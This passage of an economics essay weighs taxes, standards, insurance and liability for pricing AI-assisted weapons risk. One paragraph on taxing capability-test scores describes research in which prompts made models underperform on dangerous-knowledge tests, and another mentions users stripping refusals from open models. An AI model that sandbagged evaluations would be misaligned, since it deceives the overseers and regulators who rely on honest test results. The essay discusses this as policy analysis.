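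Suppose there are ten equally bad threats, and society would permanently give up 15% of its consumption to remove any one of them. Removing a threat costs 12% of whatever consumption is left. Each project passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone, but removing all ten would take 72% of consumption. With an η of 2 and a standard model of long-run growth, society would give up only about 64% to be rid of them all. Each payment leaves people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Each threat removed also makes the future better, which leaves less to gain from removing another.

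In symbols, the government should choose the set of threats that makes

(1 + sum of benefits) / (product of cost factors)

as large as possible. With an η of 2, each benefit is 1/(1 − 0.15) − 1, or 0.176, and each cost factor is 1/(1 − 0.12), or 1.136. The ratio is 1 if the government does nothing, 1.035 if it removes one threat, 1.048 for two and 1.042 for three. It should therefore remove two. Removing five or more would be worse than removing none, although every project looked worthwhile on its own.

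The interaction between threats matters only when the sums are large. Righetti's $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world's output. Ten threats of that size would together justify spending just under 1%, and adding their separate values would give almost exactly the right total. But an authority that accepted a value like Weitzman's 83% for one kind of catastrophe would also have to decide what to spend on preventing nuclear war and climate change in order to set its tax for engineered pandemics.

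## Taxes, permits and standards when the damage is uncertain

To set a Pigouvian tax on weapons risk, a government would have to know how much AI adds to the chance of an attack and how much the attack would cost. Suppose experts agree only that AI adds between 0.001% and 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would cost between $10 billion and $10 trillion. The expected damage would then range from $100,000 a year, with both figures at the low end, to a million times as much, $100 billion a year, with both at the high end.

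### Picking a rate from the range

A government might want to charge something in the middle, but there are several middles.

| How the analyst picks the rate | Tax per year |
|---|---|
| Treat each tenfold range as equally likely, take the median | $100 million |
| Treat each tenfold range as equally likely, take the average | $2.1 billion |
| Treat every value between the two ends as equally likely, take the average | $25 billion |

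A Pigouvian tax should equal an average, which rules out the first row. But no evidence favours the second row's assumption over the third's, and both figures depend on the upper limit assumed for the cost of a catastrophe. If that limit is $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the second row's figure rises from $2.1 billion to about $16 billion. A government could defend any of these rates only as the result of its own assumptions.

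Even an exact figure for today's damage would not be enough to set the right tax. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) describes a factory that does 50 cents of damage with each unit it makes, but would do 20 cents with the right smoke controls and other adjustments. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would make the factory cut back too far. Similarly, a government that based a per-user fee on the harm an unfiltered AI model does would charge too much once developers had installed filters. Baumol and Oates considered starting with a tax based on current damage and revising it as the damage changed, but they doubted that the revisions would always lead to the right rate.

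### The social cost of carbon

The United States has long used a price for a harm that nobody can measure exactly. The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies used it to decide whether a regulation was worth its cost, not to tax emissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives its history since 2008, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using such estimates after a court ruling on fuel efficiency.

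| Year of estimate | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | 89 | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The worldwide figures are for a tonne emitted in 2030. The estimates are in dollars of different years, so part of the increase from 2010 to 2021 is due to inflation.

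The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future harm. At 7%, $1,000 of flood damage a century from now counts as $1.15 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 1.5% as $226. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the rate greatly affects estimates of the damage it causes. Counting harm to the whole world instead of only the United States can multiply those estimates by about seven.

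The choice of damage model has mattered much less than the choice of discount rate. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) combines three damage models with three discount rates. At a given discount rate, the highest model result for 2020 was only 9% to 19% above the lowest. EPA averaged the models but published a separate figure for each discount rate. The Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists these figures as $120, $190 and $340 for a tonne emitted in 2020. EPA's central figure was $190, which EPA (2024) compared with the $51 agencies had used before. EPA thought even the new figures were probably too low, because they count any damage the models leave out as zero.

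In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies behind the earlier estimates. Four months later, Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions. Clark (2025) explained in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the uncertainties "are too great". He listed eight, including future population, economic growth and the discount rate, and argued that agencies would give doubtful dollar figures too much weight against more concrete costs.

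EPA's February 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles shows how much the dollar value placed on a tonne of emissions can matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA estimated that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. EPA's four scenarios ranged from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion, with no dollar value for harm to the climate or to health. At $190 a tonne, the added emissions would do roughly $1.6 trillion of harm, enough to turn even the best scenario into a loss. At $8 a tonne, the harm would be about $66 billion, and the best scenario would still show a large gain.

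Agencies used this price for more than fifteen years without an exact measure of the harm. But it rose from single digits to hundreds of dollars between 2019 and 2023 and had been dropped by 2025, mostly because governments disagreed about whose harm to count, how to treat the future and whether to use a number at all. Clark's uncertainties were already known, and EPA's 2023 report had included several of them as ranges in its simulations.

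An AI developer could make almost the same argument as Clark. Its costs appear in its accounts, while the harm from an attack is a guess, so a rule that counts only concrete figures would always favour the developer. The developer would also have a stronger case than the carbon emitters did, because carbon estimates have differed by a factor of a few hundred, while the estimates in the example above differ by a factor of a million.

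### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A government that cannot find the right tax might limit the dangerous activity directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer explains that in climate policy a tax fixes what companies pay for the last unit of pollution but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain.

Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better, thirty-five years before he published his dismal theorem. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considers a good such as clean air. Here the good can be safety, measured in units of safeguards. Let q be the amount of safety that developers provide, and q̂ the amount the government would order with what it knows now. Near q̂, the cost and the benefit of one more unit are

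marginal cost = C′ + α + C″(q − q̂)

marginal benefit = B′ + β + B″(q − q̂).

C′ and B′ are the government's best estimates at q̂. They are equal, because the government picks q̂ to make them so. The government's errors, α and β, are zero on average. C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as safety increases. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit prevents less harm than the one before. The comparison then takes five steps:

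1. If the government orders a quantity, developers provide q̂ whatever it costs.
2. If the government sets a price, it charges C′ for each missing unit of safety. Developers know their own costs, so they add safety until the marginal cost equals C′. They end up d units away from q̂, where d = −α/C″. When safety turns out to be expensive, they provide less of it.
3. Compared with q̂, this changes society's net benefit by (β − α)d + ½(B″ − C″)d².
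4. If the two errors are unrelated, βd averages zero. Let σ² be the variance of α, meaning the average of α². Then −αd averages σ²/C″, and d² averages σ²/C″².
5. Putting these averages into the third step gives the advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the quantity is better if Δ is negative. Suppose the marginal cost of safety rises by $1 million with each unit, and the government's estimate is equally likely to be $2 million too high or too low, so σ² is 4. If the marginal benefit falls by only $0.5 million with each unit, Δ is $1 million in favour of the price. If it falls by $4 million, Δ is −$6 million. Under the price, developers who find safety expensive would then provide two units less than planned, saving $22 million while the public loses protection worth $28 million.

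The government's error about the benefit, β, cancels out. If each unit of safety is worth $5 million more than the government thinks, the public loses an extra $10 million when developers with high costs leave out two units, and gains an extra $10 million when developers with low costs add two. Uncertainty about the damage therefore gives no reason to prefer either a tax or a limit, because it makes both miss the best level of safety by the same amount on average.

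Weitzman shows that fixing a quantity becomes more attractive relative to a tax when safety is unexpectedly expensive in the same cases where it is most valuable. That seems likely for AI, because a model that knows far more biology than expected is more dangerous, and its dangerous knowledge is also harder to block without ruining the model for medical researchers. Under a tax, the developer would cut back on safeguards when the public most needed them.

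Setting a quantity also tends to work better than setting a price when damage rises steeply at a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but there might be too few. In the numerical example, if the marginal benefit fell by $40 million with each unit instead of $4 million, the advantage of a quantity would grow from $6 million to $78 million. The damage from an AI model might have such a threshold at the point where a beginner could complete the last stage of an attack that used to fail.

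But the government has to know roughly where the threshold is. Suppose an attack costs $1 billion if safety is below some threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on a 100-unit scale. Each extra unit of safety has a 1-in-100 chance of being the one that prevents the attack, so each is worth $10 million. The expected marginal benefit is flat, B″ is zero, and a price is better under the formula. Limits therefore suit dangers that experts can locate, such as a stage of an attack at which nearly all beginners now fail.

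Uncertainty about costs may be a reason for the government to return to a limit. Economists have mostly preferred carbon taxes to permits, partly because of Weitzman's formula. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, finds that permits do better when nobody can give probabilities for how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises. He uses a cautious rule that judges each policy by the least favourable plausible probabilities. Weitzman reaches a similar result without that rule, since more uncertainty about how fast the cost rises also favours permits in an extended version of his formula. This rate is at least as uncertain for AI safeguards, because a filter that is cheap this year may be easy to defeat the next.

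Weitzman also mentions a practical reason for choosing a quantity over a price, and it may matter most for AI. A regulator can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A price is at a serious disadvantage when a pass-or-fail check is easy and continuous measurement is difficult. An inspector can confirm that an AI developer screens biology questions or keeps a model on its own servers, but nobody can measure how many dollars of expected harm this prevents.

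### Setting the standard first

Baumol and Oates had already proposed a way to keep taxes without measuring the damage. A government first sets a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, knowing that it is somewhat arbitrary. It then taxes waste, raising the rate until the river meets the standard. *Efficiency without optimality* traces this two-step approach to the late 1960s and describes a second version, suggested by John Dales in 1968, in which polluters trade permits instead of paying a tax.

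The tax achieves the standard at the lowest cost, whether or not the standard is correct. Each firm cuts its waste until cutting one more unit would cost more than the tax. Every firm therefore stops at the same marginal cost, and shifting cuts between firms couldn't save money. Baumol and Oates cite one estimate that uniform taxes would have cleaned up a body of water for about half the cost of direct controls.

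A tax can achieve the same reduction as a uniform standard at lower cost, but this saving may disappear when the standard is about AI misuse. Suppose testers send 10,000 dangerous requests to each of two equally capable models, and 100 get through to each. The government wants to cut the total number of failures from 200 to 100. Developer A can fix each failure for $10,000 and developer B for $100,000. If both have to fix half of their failures, the cost is $5.5 million. If the government instead charges $20,000 for each remaining failure, A fixes all 100 of its failures for $1 million, and B fixes none and pays $2 million in tax. The total still falls to 100, but the fixes cost less than a fifth as much.

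But attackers can use B's model, which is as easy to misuse as before. Smoke from two chimneys mixes in the air, so a city's air improves whichever factory cuts its emissions. The proof in Baumol and Oates's appendix relies on a limit on the total waste from all plants, but a total is the wrong target when one easily misused model is enough for an attack. Tradable permits have the same flaw, since A could sell its unused allowance to B. Pan and Cheng mention cap-and-trade as an alternative to their tax, but it would need a rule against such trades.

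A standard for AI misuse would therefore have to apply to each model separately. A charge could still help, because each developer could choose its cheapest way to meet the standard, but developers could not divide the work among themselves.

A government that taxes river pollution can test the water every week and adjust the tax, but a year without a weapons attack provides almost no information about whether an AI tax is high enough. Testers can count how many dangerous requests get past a model's safeguards, so a government could raise the tax until that number fell to its target. It would still have to judge how much a lower number reduces the chance of an attack.

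Baumol and Oates would use such standards sparingly, because a government that needs one knows too little to be sure of its effects. They recommend standards where the activity clearly does great harm and can be reduced at low cost. Requiring a company to screen for requests for help with known weapons probably qualifies, because the screening costs little compared with the expected harm from even a small chance of a mass killing. Restricting all advanced biology would be much harder to justify this way, because it would also hold back medicine.

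### A charge that changes as people learn

The right charge may also depend on how much people can learn by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Society doesn't know at first whether it is dangerous, and becomes more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. In their model, society does best by adopting the technology slowly at first and faster later.

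They also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and delay gives society time to learn whether it will. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. Setting the same tax on the technology in every industry helps but is usually not enough, because the danger varies by use.

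This is a good argument against a flat tax on AI, which would treat a translation service like a virology assistant. It also suggests a charge on dangerous uses could start high and fall as evidence of safety came in. The argument about waiting is weaker for weapons, because we would learn little from even ten years without an attack. Delay is useful mainly if someone spends the time on laboratory trials and better safeguards.

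### What to tax

Several of the AI levies proposed in 2025 and 2026 would tax amounts that accountants or utilities already record, such as stock, profits and electricity. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to Axios that AI companies might give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, to help people who lose income to AI. None of these levies would reward a developer for a better biology filter. Pan and Cheng's tax would, but its base is a model's "evaluated potential" to contribute to weapons risk, and someone would have to convert that into a taxable quantity.

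A tax on the computation used in training would be fairly easy to collect, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the link between computation and a model's ability keeps changing. Pan and Cheng report that DeepSeek's innovations cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%. If the whole saving came from using less computation, the tax on an equally dangerous model would fall from $10 million to $400,000. Pan and Cheng cite the 96% to show that the industry could afford a moderate tax, but it is also a good reason not to base the tax on computation.

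**Tested ability.** A tax on dangerous-capability test scores would be more closely tied to the risk, but it would reward developers for scoring badly. If the rate jumped at a score of 50%, a developer whose model scored 51% could cut its tax sharply by having the model get a few more answers wrong. Volkswagen gamed emissions tests in a similar way. In 2015 it admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

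Test scores can also understate an AI model's abilities. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests. A tax authority could respond with secret questions, surprise tests after release and heavy fines. It could also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, as OpenAI did before its open release, but it would then need much the same access and expertise as the developers. A developer could also lower a model's score honestly by removing biology from the training data, which would make the model safer but less useful to doctors.

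Access is probably the most practical tax base, because an inspector can easily see whether a model is free to download, on sale to anyone or restricted to approved customers. It is also crude, since a weak open model may be harmless and a strong restricted one may leak. The size of the discount for restricting access would be largely a guess, as it was in Anterola and colleagues' calculation.

**Safeguard failures.** Developers have the most control over how often their safeguards fail, so a charge per failure gives them a clear reason to improve them. But the failure rate can make a model look safer than it is. If 0.5% of dangerous requests get through, someone who can make 500 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. An authority should therefore also test whether the developer notices and bans people who keep trying. The result would also depend on the testers'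 skill, so a developer that chose its own testers would have a reason to hire less skilled ones.

It is probably best to tax developers at a set rate for each level of access and add a surcharge for failures that outside testers find. Such a tax would be less precise than it looks. Its main advantage is that developers could lower their bills mostly by doing things that plausibly make the public safer.

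### Open models and moving abroad

A combined base still works badly for open models. Once users remove an open model's refusals, its failure rate may be close to 100%. An authority would have to tax the model as if it had no safeguards, so the developer would gain nothing by including any. Taxing whoever removes the safeguards would be fairer, but that person may be an anonymous hobbyist who can't afford the tax.

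The government would also have to collect the whole charge at release, so its size would again depend on the discount rate. If a release adds $20 million a year to the expected loss indefinitely, the one-time charge is $1 billion at a discount rate of 2% and $286 million at 7%. Charging only for a six-month head start, as in the earlier example, would cut the charge to $10 million. Most developers of open models earn little directly from a release, so even a $286 million charge would usually amount to a ban.

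A developer could also move abroad to avoid the tax. If the tax there is $50 million a year lower, almost any developer that can move for less than that has a reason to go. The danger stays the same, since people anywhere can use the model, but the government loses the revenue and its inspectors lose access.

Carbon taxes have this problem too. For goods imported from January 2026 on, the European Union makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing steel, cement and some other materials, so that factories gain less by moving. Governments could similarly tax AI where customers use it, which may be one reason Pan and Cheng would tax consumers as well as developers. This would work for companies that sell subscriptions, but for models that are free to download, the club would have to rely on its control of chips, which affects only future models.

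### Whether offsets cancel the risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so planting enough trees can in principle cancel a power plant's emissions. Weapons risks are not interchangeable. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, and its developer pays for software that cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion radiological attack by one percentage point. The first raises the expected loss by $100 million a year and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the developer would owe nothing if offsets were allowed. But the public would have gained some protection from a disaster it could recover from and taken on a new chance of one a hundred times as costly.

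The two figures would also be guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the tax would be zero even though the true balance could be anywhere from $990 million of added harm to $990 million of protection.

Carbon offsets have often failed even though they are measured in a common unit. In 2023 Thales West and colleagues examined forest projects in six countries that sold offsets and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. An offset is worth something only if the work would not have happened without it, which is often doubtful for AI tools. Several of Pan and Cheng's examples began without offsets. Toshiba already uses machine learning to check customers against export-control lists, and two US national laboratories are developing a model to warn inspectors when someone may be diverting nuclear material. Pan and Cheng argue that companies have too little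 reason to build more such tools. They may be right, but a developer could claim credit for a product it had already planned to sell.

A government could avoid much of this by keeping the tax and the spending separate. Developers would pay the full charge, and the government would buy the most useful defences from anyone who could supply them. If it allowed offsets, it could limit them to defences against the kind of weapon whose risk the model increases, and give credit only for results that outsiders had checked. The developer of a biology model might then earn some credit for a better detector of suspicious DNA orders, but would earn none for software that guards reactors.

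### What a rough charge can still do

Supporters of a tax can accept nearly all of this and still want one. They argue that a rough charge can rank models, and that a developer that pays less for a safer model has a reason to make it safer even if every rate is wrong. This argument is persuasive for cheap safeguards. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and halves the expected damage from a model. It is worth buying if that damage would otherwise exceed $4 million a year. If the damage lies in the range given at the start of this section, and each tenfold interval is equally likely, there is about an 86% chance that it does, so the government can want the filter without knowing whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion.

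The reply works less well for expensive decisions. If withholding a model from the public would cost society $5 billion a year in lost medicine and science, whether to withhold it depends on exactly the part of the range that nobody can narrow. Supporters also need the ranking to be right, but a model that looks safer in tests may only be better at hiding its abilities. A rule requiring every developer to install the filter would achieve much of the same benefit without a tax. The charge has an advantage over the rule only if developers can find something better or cheaper than the filter.

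One tax design requires the government to estimate only the differences in risk between models. France has charged buyers of high-emission cars and paid buyers of low-emission ones since 2008, and a government could do the same with AI developers. If three models had risk scores of 1, 2 and 6, the average would be 3. At $5 million a point, the riskiest developer would pay $15 million, and the other two would receive $10 million and $5 million. The industry as a whole would pay nothing, so a mistaken rate would be less likely to suppress AI in general. But the second developer would receive $5 million for releasing a model that may be dangerous, only because a rival had released a worse one. To prevent that, the government would have to set a minimum safety standard for receiving payments, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable without knowing how much risk the models pose.

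## Insurance and liability for catastrophic losses

Some lawyers and economists would leave the pricing of catastrophic AI risks to insurers because an insurer, unlike a tax authority, loses its own money if it sets the price too low. If courts could make a developer pay for an attack that its model had contributed to, the developer would want insurance, and the premium would work like a tax that varied with the danger. This would require insurers to be willing to sell the cover and to base the premium on how dangerous the model was.

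### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of capital, which is the return investors want on the money the insurer keeps ready for claims. An insurer that is unsure of the odds will usually charge extra.

Suppose an insurer sells cover that pays $1 billion if a catastrophe happens. The annual chance is between 0.1% and 1%, so the expected loss is between $1 million and $10 million a year. But the insurer may need the whole $1 billion at once. If it holds the full sum, and investors want an annual return 8 percentage points above that of safe bonds, the capital costs $80 million a year.

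In surveys around 1990, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked actuaries and underwriters to price risks such as earthquakes, sometimes with a known probability and sometimes with one that experts disputed. Underwriters typically charged about 20% to 40% more when the probability was ambiguous, and about 40% to 80% more when the size of the loss was uncertain as well. The groups were small and the policies hypothetical, but the result suggests that professionals are as cautious about unknown odds as the people who bet on Ellsberg's urn.

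With a 50% surcharge on the expected loss, the premium for the $1 billion layer would be $81.5 million at the low end of the range and $95 million at the high end, before expenses. A catastrophe that is ten times as likely therefore costs only 17% more to insure, whereas a Pigouvian tax on the same risk would be ten times as high. The premium is a poor measure of the danger, but unlike the tax, it ensures that there is money for the victims.

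Insurers avoid most of the capital cost when their risks are unrelated. An insurer with 100 such layers, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim, would expect one claim a year and have only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of more than five. It could hold $5 billion in capital instead of $100 billion, which would cut the capital cost per layer from $80 million to $4 million. If a single event could trigger all 100 layers, the insurer would need the full $100 billion.

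### Why weapons attacks are hard to insure

Insurance textbooks list conditions that make a risk easy to insure. House fires meet most of them, and CBRN attacks meet few.

| What insurers want | House fires | CBRN attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Millions of houses | Few attacks, most of them small |
| Independent losses | Usually | One attack can affect thousands of policies |
| Losses that happen by chance | Usually | Attackers choose targets and adapt |
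| Losses that are easy to measure | The cost of rebuilding | Illness and contamination can last for years |
| A limit on the largest loss | The value of the house | No clear limit if the agent is contagious |
| A premium that customers will pay | Usually | Often many times the expected loss |

Insurers can cover some risks that don't meet all of these conditions. They cover theft, although burglars choose their targets, and hurricanes, although one storm can damage thousands of houses. A chemical attack on one building would do limited damage, so a specialist insurer can also cover it, with a low limit. An engineered pandemic meets none of the conditions in the table.

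Most ordinary insurance policies exclude CBRN losses or pay only small amounts for them, according to *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025). The report was published jointly by the Geneva Association, a global association of insurers, and IFTRIP, a forum of national terrorism pools (schemes in which insurers share a risk, often with government backing). Both groups would benefit from more government support, but the exclusions can be seen in the policies themselves.

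National insurance pools fill part of the gap in cover for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Britain's and Spain's pools cover all four kinds, with unlimited state guarantees for some types of insurance. The Dutch pool covers all but nuclear attacks, Australia's covers only chemical and biological ones, and South Africa's and Austria's cover none. Most of the pools pay for property damage and business interruption but not for claims by injured third parties. An AI developer would mainly face such claims, so the existing pools would be little help to it.

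The French state reinsurer modelled a small radiological bomb on the Champs-Élysées and estimated insured losses of €10.7 billion, excluding deaths and injuries. About three quarters of this was for property. The reinsurer and the state would pay 54%, and private insurers and reinsurers would pay the rest. In a pandemic, property would make up the smaller share of losses, because most of the harm would be to people.

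### Bonds that pay after a disaster

Insurers can also pass a risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. The investors receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The British pool's 2022 bond provides £100 million and covers CBRN attacks. This is useful to the pool, but it is about 1% of the loss in the Paris scenario.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to help poor countries, and added about $105 million of cover through similar contracts. The payout depended on published figures for deaths, the spread of the disease and the time since the outbreak began. Nobody had to measure the economic damage or prove who caused it, which would be a great advantage after an attack of disputed origin.

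The disadvantage is that the formula can miss a real disaster. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. COVID-19 met the conditions at the end of March 2020, after it had killed tens of thousands of people. The bonds and contracts paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each, months after the money would have done the most good.

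A bond for engineered pandemics could use a similar formula, and its interest rate would give a rough market price for the risk. But the rate would cover all engineered pandemics, whether or not AI contributed, so it would not isolate the risk added by any one model. It would also include what investors charge for capital and ambiguity.

### The American terrorism backstop

Standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism before September 2001 (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026). After the 9/11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers abandoned the market, according to the bankers' association quoted in *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Congress brought them back in 2002 with a backstop, a government promise to pay insured losses above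 a stated amount.

Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. If the government certifies an attack as terrorism, it pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year. An insurer that excludes CBRN losses from its ordinary policy can also exclude them from its terrorism cover, so government support for CBRN losses comes mainly through compulsory insurance for injured workers.

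The sponsor of the House bill to extend the US terrorism risk insurance programme said that the programme has never had a claim (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). It is due to expire at the end of 2027. By late September 2026 both chambers had passed seven-year extensions, but they still disagreed about important thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

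The backstop has kept terrorism insurance available, but it makes premiums reflect risk less closely. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers its money later through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders. If a safeguard cuts expected losses above the deductible by $10 million a year, the insurer saves only $2 million and the government saves the rest, so the insurer has less reason to reward the customer who installed it. Some people in the industry now want a similar backstop for AI liability. If it worked the same way, the customers of careful developers would help pay for disasters caused by careless ones.

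### Capped liability for nuclear plants

Nuclear power comes closer to the arrangement AI insurance would need, because the law makes the operator liable. In most countries, the operator must carry insurance and pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims can claim only from the operator. In return, the law caps the operator's liability.

In the United States, insurers cover the first $500 million of losses from an accident at a nuclear power site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 94 large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The insurance and these contributions together provide about $16.1 billion. Victims would depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that.

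A 2024 US Treasury report sets out who would pay for two attacks on a plant modelled on Indian Point, near New York City. In one, terrorists crash an airliner into a reactor without causing a large release of radiation. In the other, attackers disable the safety systems, and radiation spreads about 50 miles south over heavily populated areas. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP give each payer's share of the losses.

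| Who would pay | Airliner crash | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers and reinsurers | 16% | 0.4% |
| Terrorism backstop | 59% | 1.4% |
| Reactor owners' joint contributions | none | 6.5% |
| Nobody under existing cover | 25% | 91.7% |
| Total loss | $4.6 billion | $245.9 billion |

Insurance and the backstop work well for the smaller attack, but victims of the larger one would have to rely on Congress for nearly all their compensation. Economists have long called the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for the risk above it.

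### Insurers' retreat from AI

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard corporate policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, and says Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

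In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from such systems, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

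The insurers behind these filings were worried about lawsuits over invented facts, deepfake fraud and bad advice from chatbots, so the filings do not show that they expect an AI-assisted pandemic. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. The industry fears that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Covering those claims, like covering the 100 layers that a single event could trigger, would require very expensive capital.

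By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes cyber insurers that now expressly cover failures caused by AI, though often with low limits and sometimes with an exception for events that affect many customers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, represents buyers, so it would be expected to oppose AI exclusions. It has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step, and it will advise clients to avoid those that do.

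The insurance cover on sale is far smaller than the losses a catastrophe would cause. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re says it limits cover for errors by AI models to $50 million. It also quotes the head of a specialist insurer, who says that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

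### A terrorism exercise for AI

Even if insurers will not sell the cover, they might help to estimate the losses. Every year the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. The question is part of the "data call", a survey that has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in the programme.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury supplies the exact coordinates and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. It asks each insurer to work out which of its policies would pay, how much falls within its deductible, and how it would share the rest with the government, but not how likely the attack is.

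Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Carpenter also co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, which proposed pairing scenario writers with underwriters. In the new essay, they argue that war games already produce stories about AI disasters, but usually not systematic estimates of the damage. Insurers have the staff and computers to make such estimates, and they do similar work every day with their own money at stake. The government can also compel nearly all of them to take part, which a private organiser could not do. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

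Carpenter and his co-authors cite the modelled nuclear sabotage, with losses above $240 billion, as an example of what such work can produce. But the example also shows a weakness in asking insurers to estimate losses. Existing cover would pay only about 8% of that loss, so insurers who counted only their own policies and the backstop would miss most of the harm. They would also miss most of the harm from an engineered pandemic, which their policies largely exclude. For AI, insurers would have to estimate total losses, including deaths, and they have no special knowledge of many of these.

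They also consider whether the exercise would work at the scale of an AI disaster. A terrorist attack usually happens in one place, but an AI catastrophe could be global, and one failure might cause others. They reply that insurers could draw on their knowledge of similar events. The damage from a cyberattack, for example, may be much the same whether or not the attackers used AI. This is a good answer for a hacked power grid but a weaker one for a pandemic, where the harm depends on how far the disease spreads.

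A related worry is that the scenarios are too specific. An estimate for one group of data centres in Virginia is of little use for judging an attack on another kind of target. Carpenter and colleagues reply that nobody can know which scenarios are plausible without testing some, and that in the autumn of 2001 people also thought terrorism was uninsurable. A large market for terrorism insurance has since developed, but it has a government backstop and has faced no major claims, so it has not yet been tested.

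The weakest argument is that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes, because an insurer that only has to estimate the cost of a scenario has no chance to call it far-fetched. The existing exercise could help set a weapons tax by estimating the harm from a successful attack, but it would not estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success or AI's contribution to either. The Treasury could also ask insurers for a probability, but they would probably have to get it from the same experts as everyone else.

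### When the developer cannot pay

Liability has a large advantage over a tax because a court acts after the harm and can see how large it was, so nobody has to predict the death toll. But a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment-proof problem", in which a party can't pay in full for the harm it causes, in 1986. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model causes a $1 trillion loss. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so it bears 5% of the harm. If the annual chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million.

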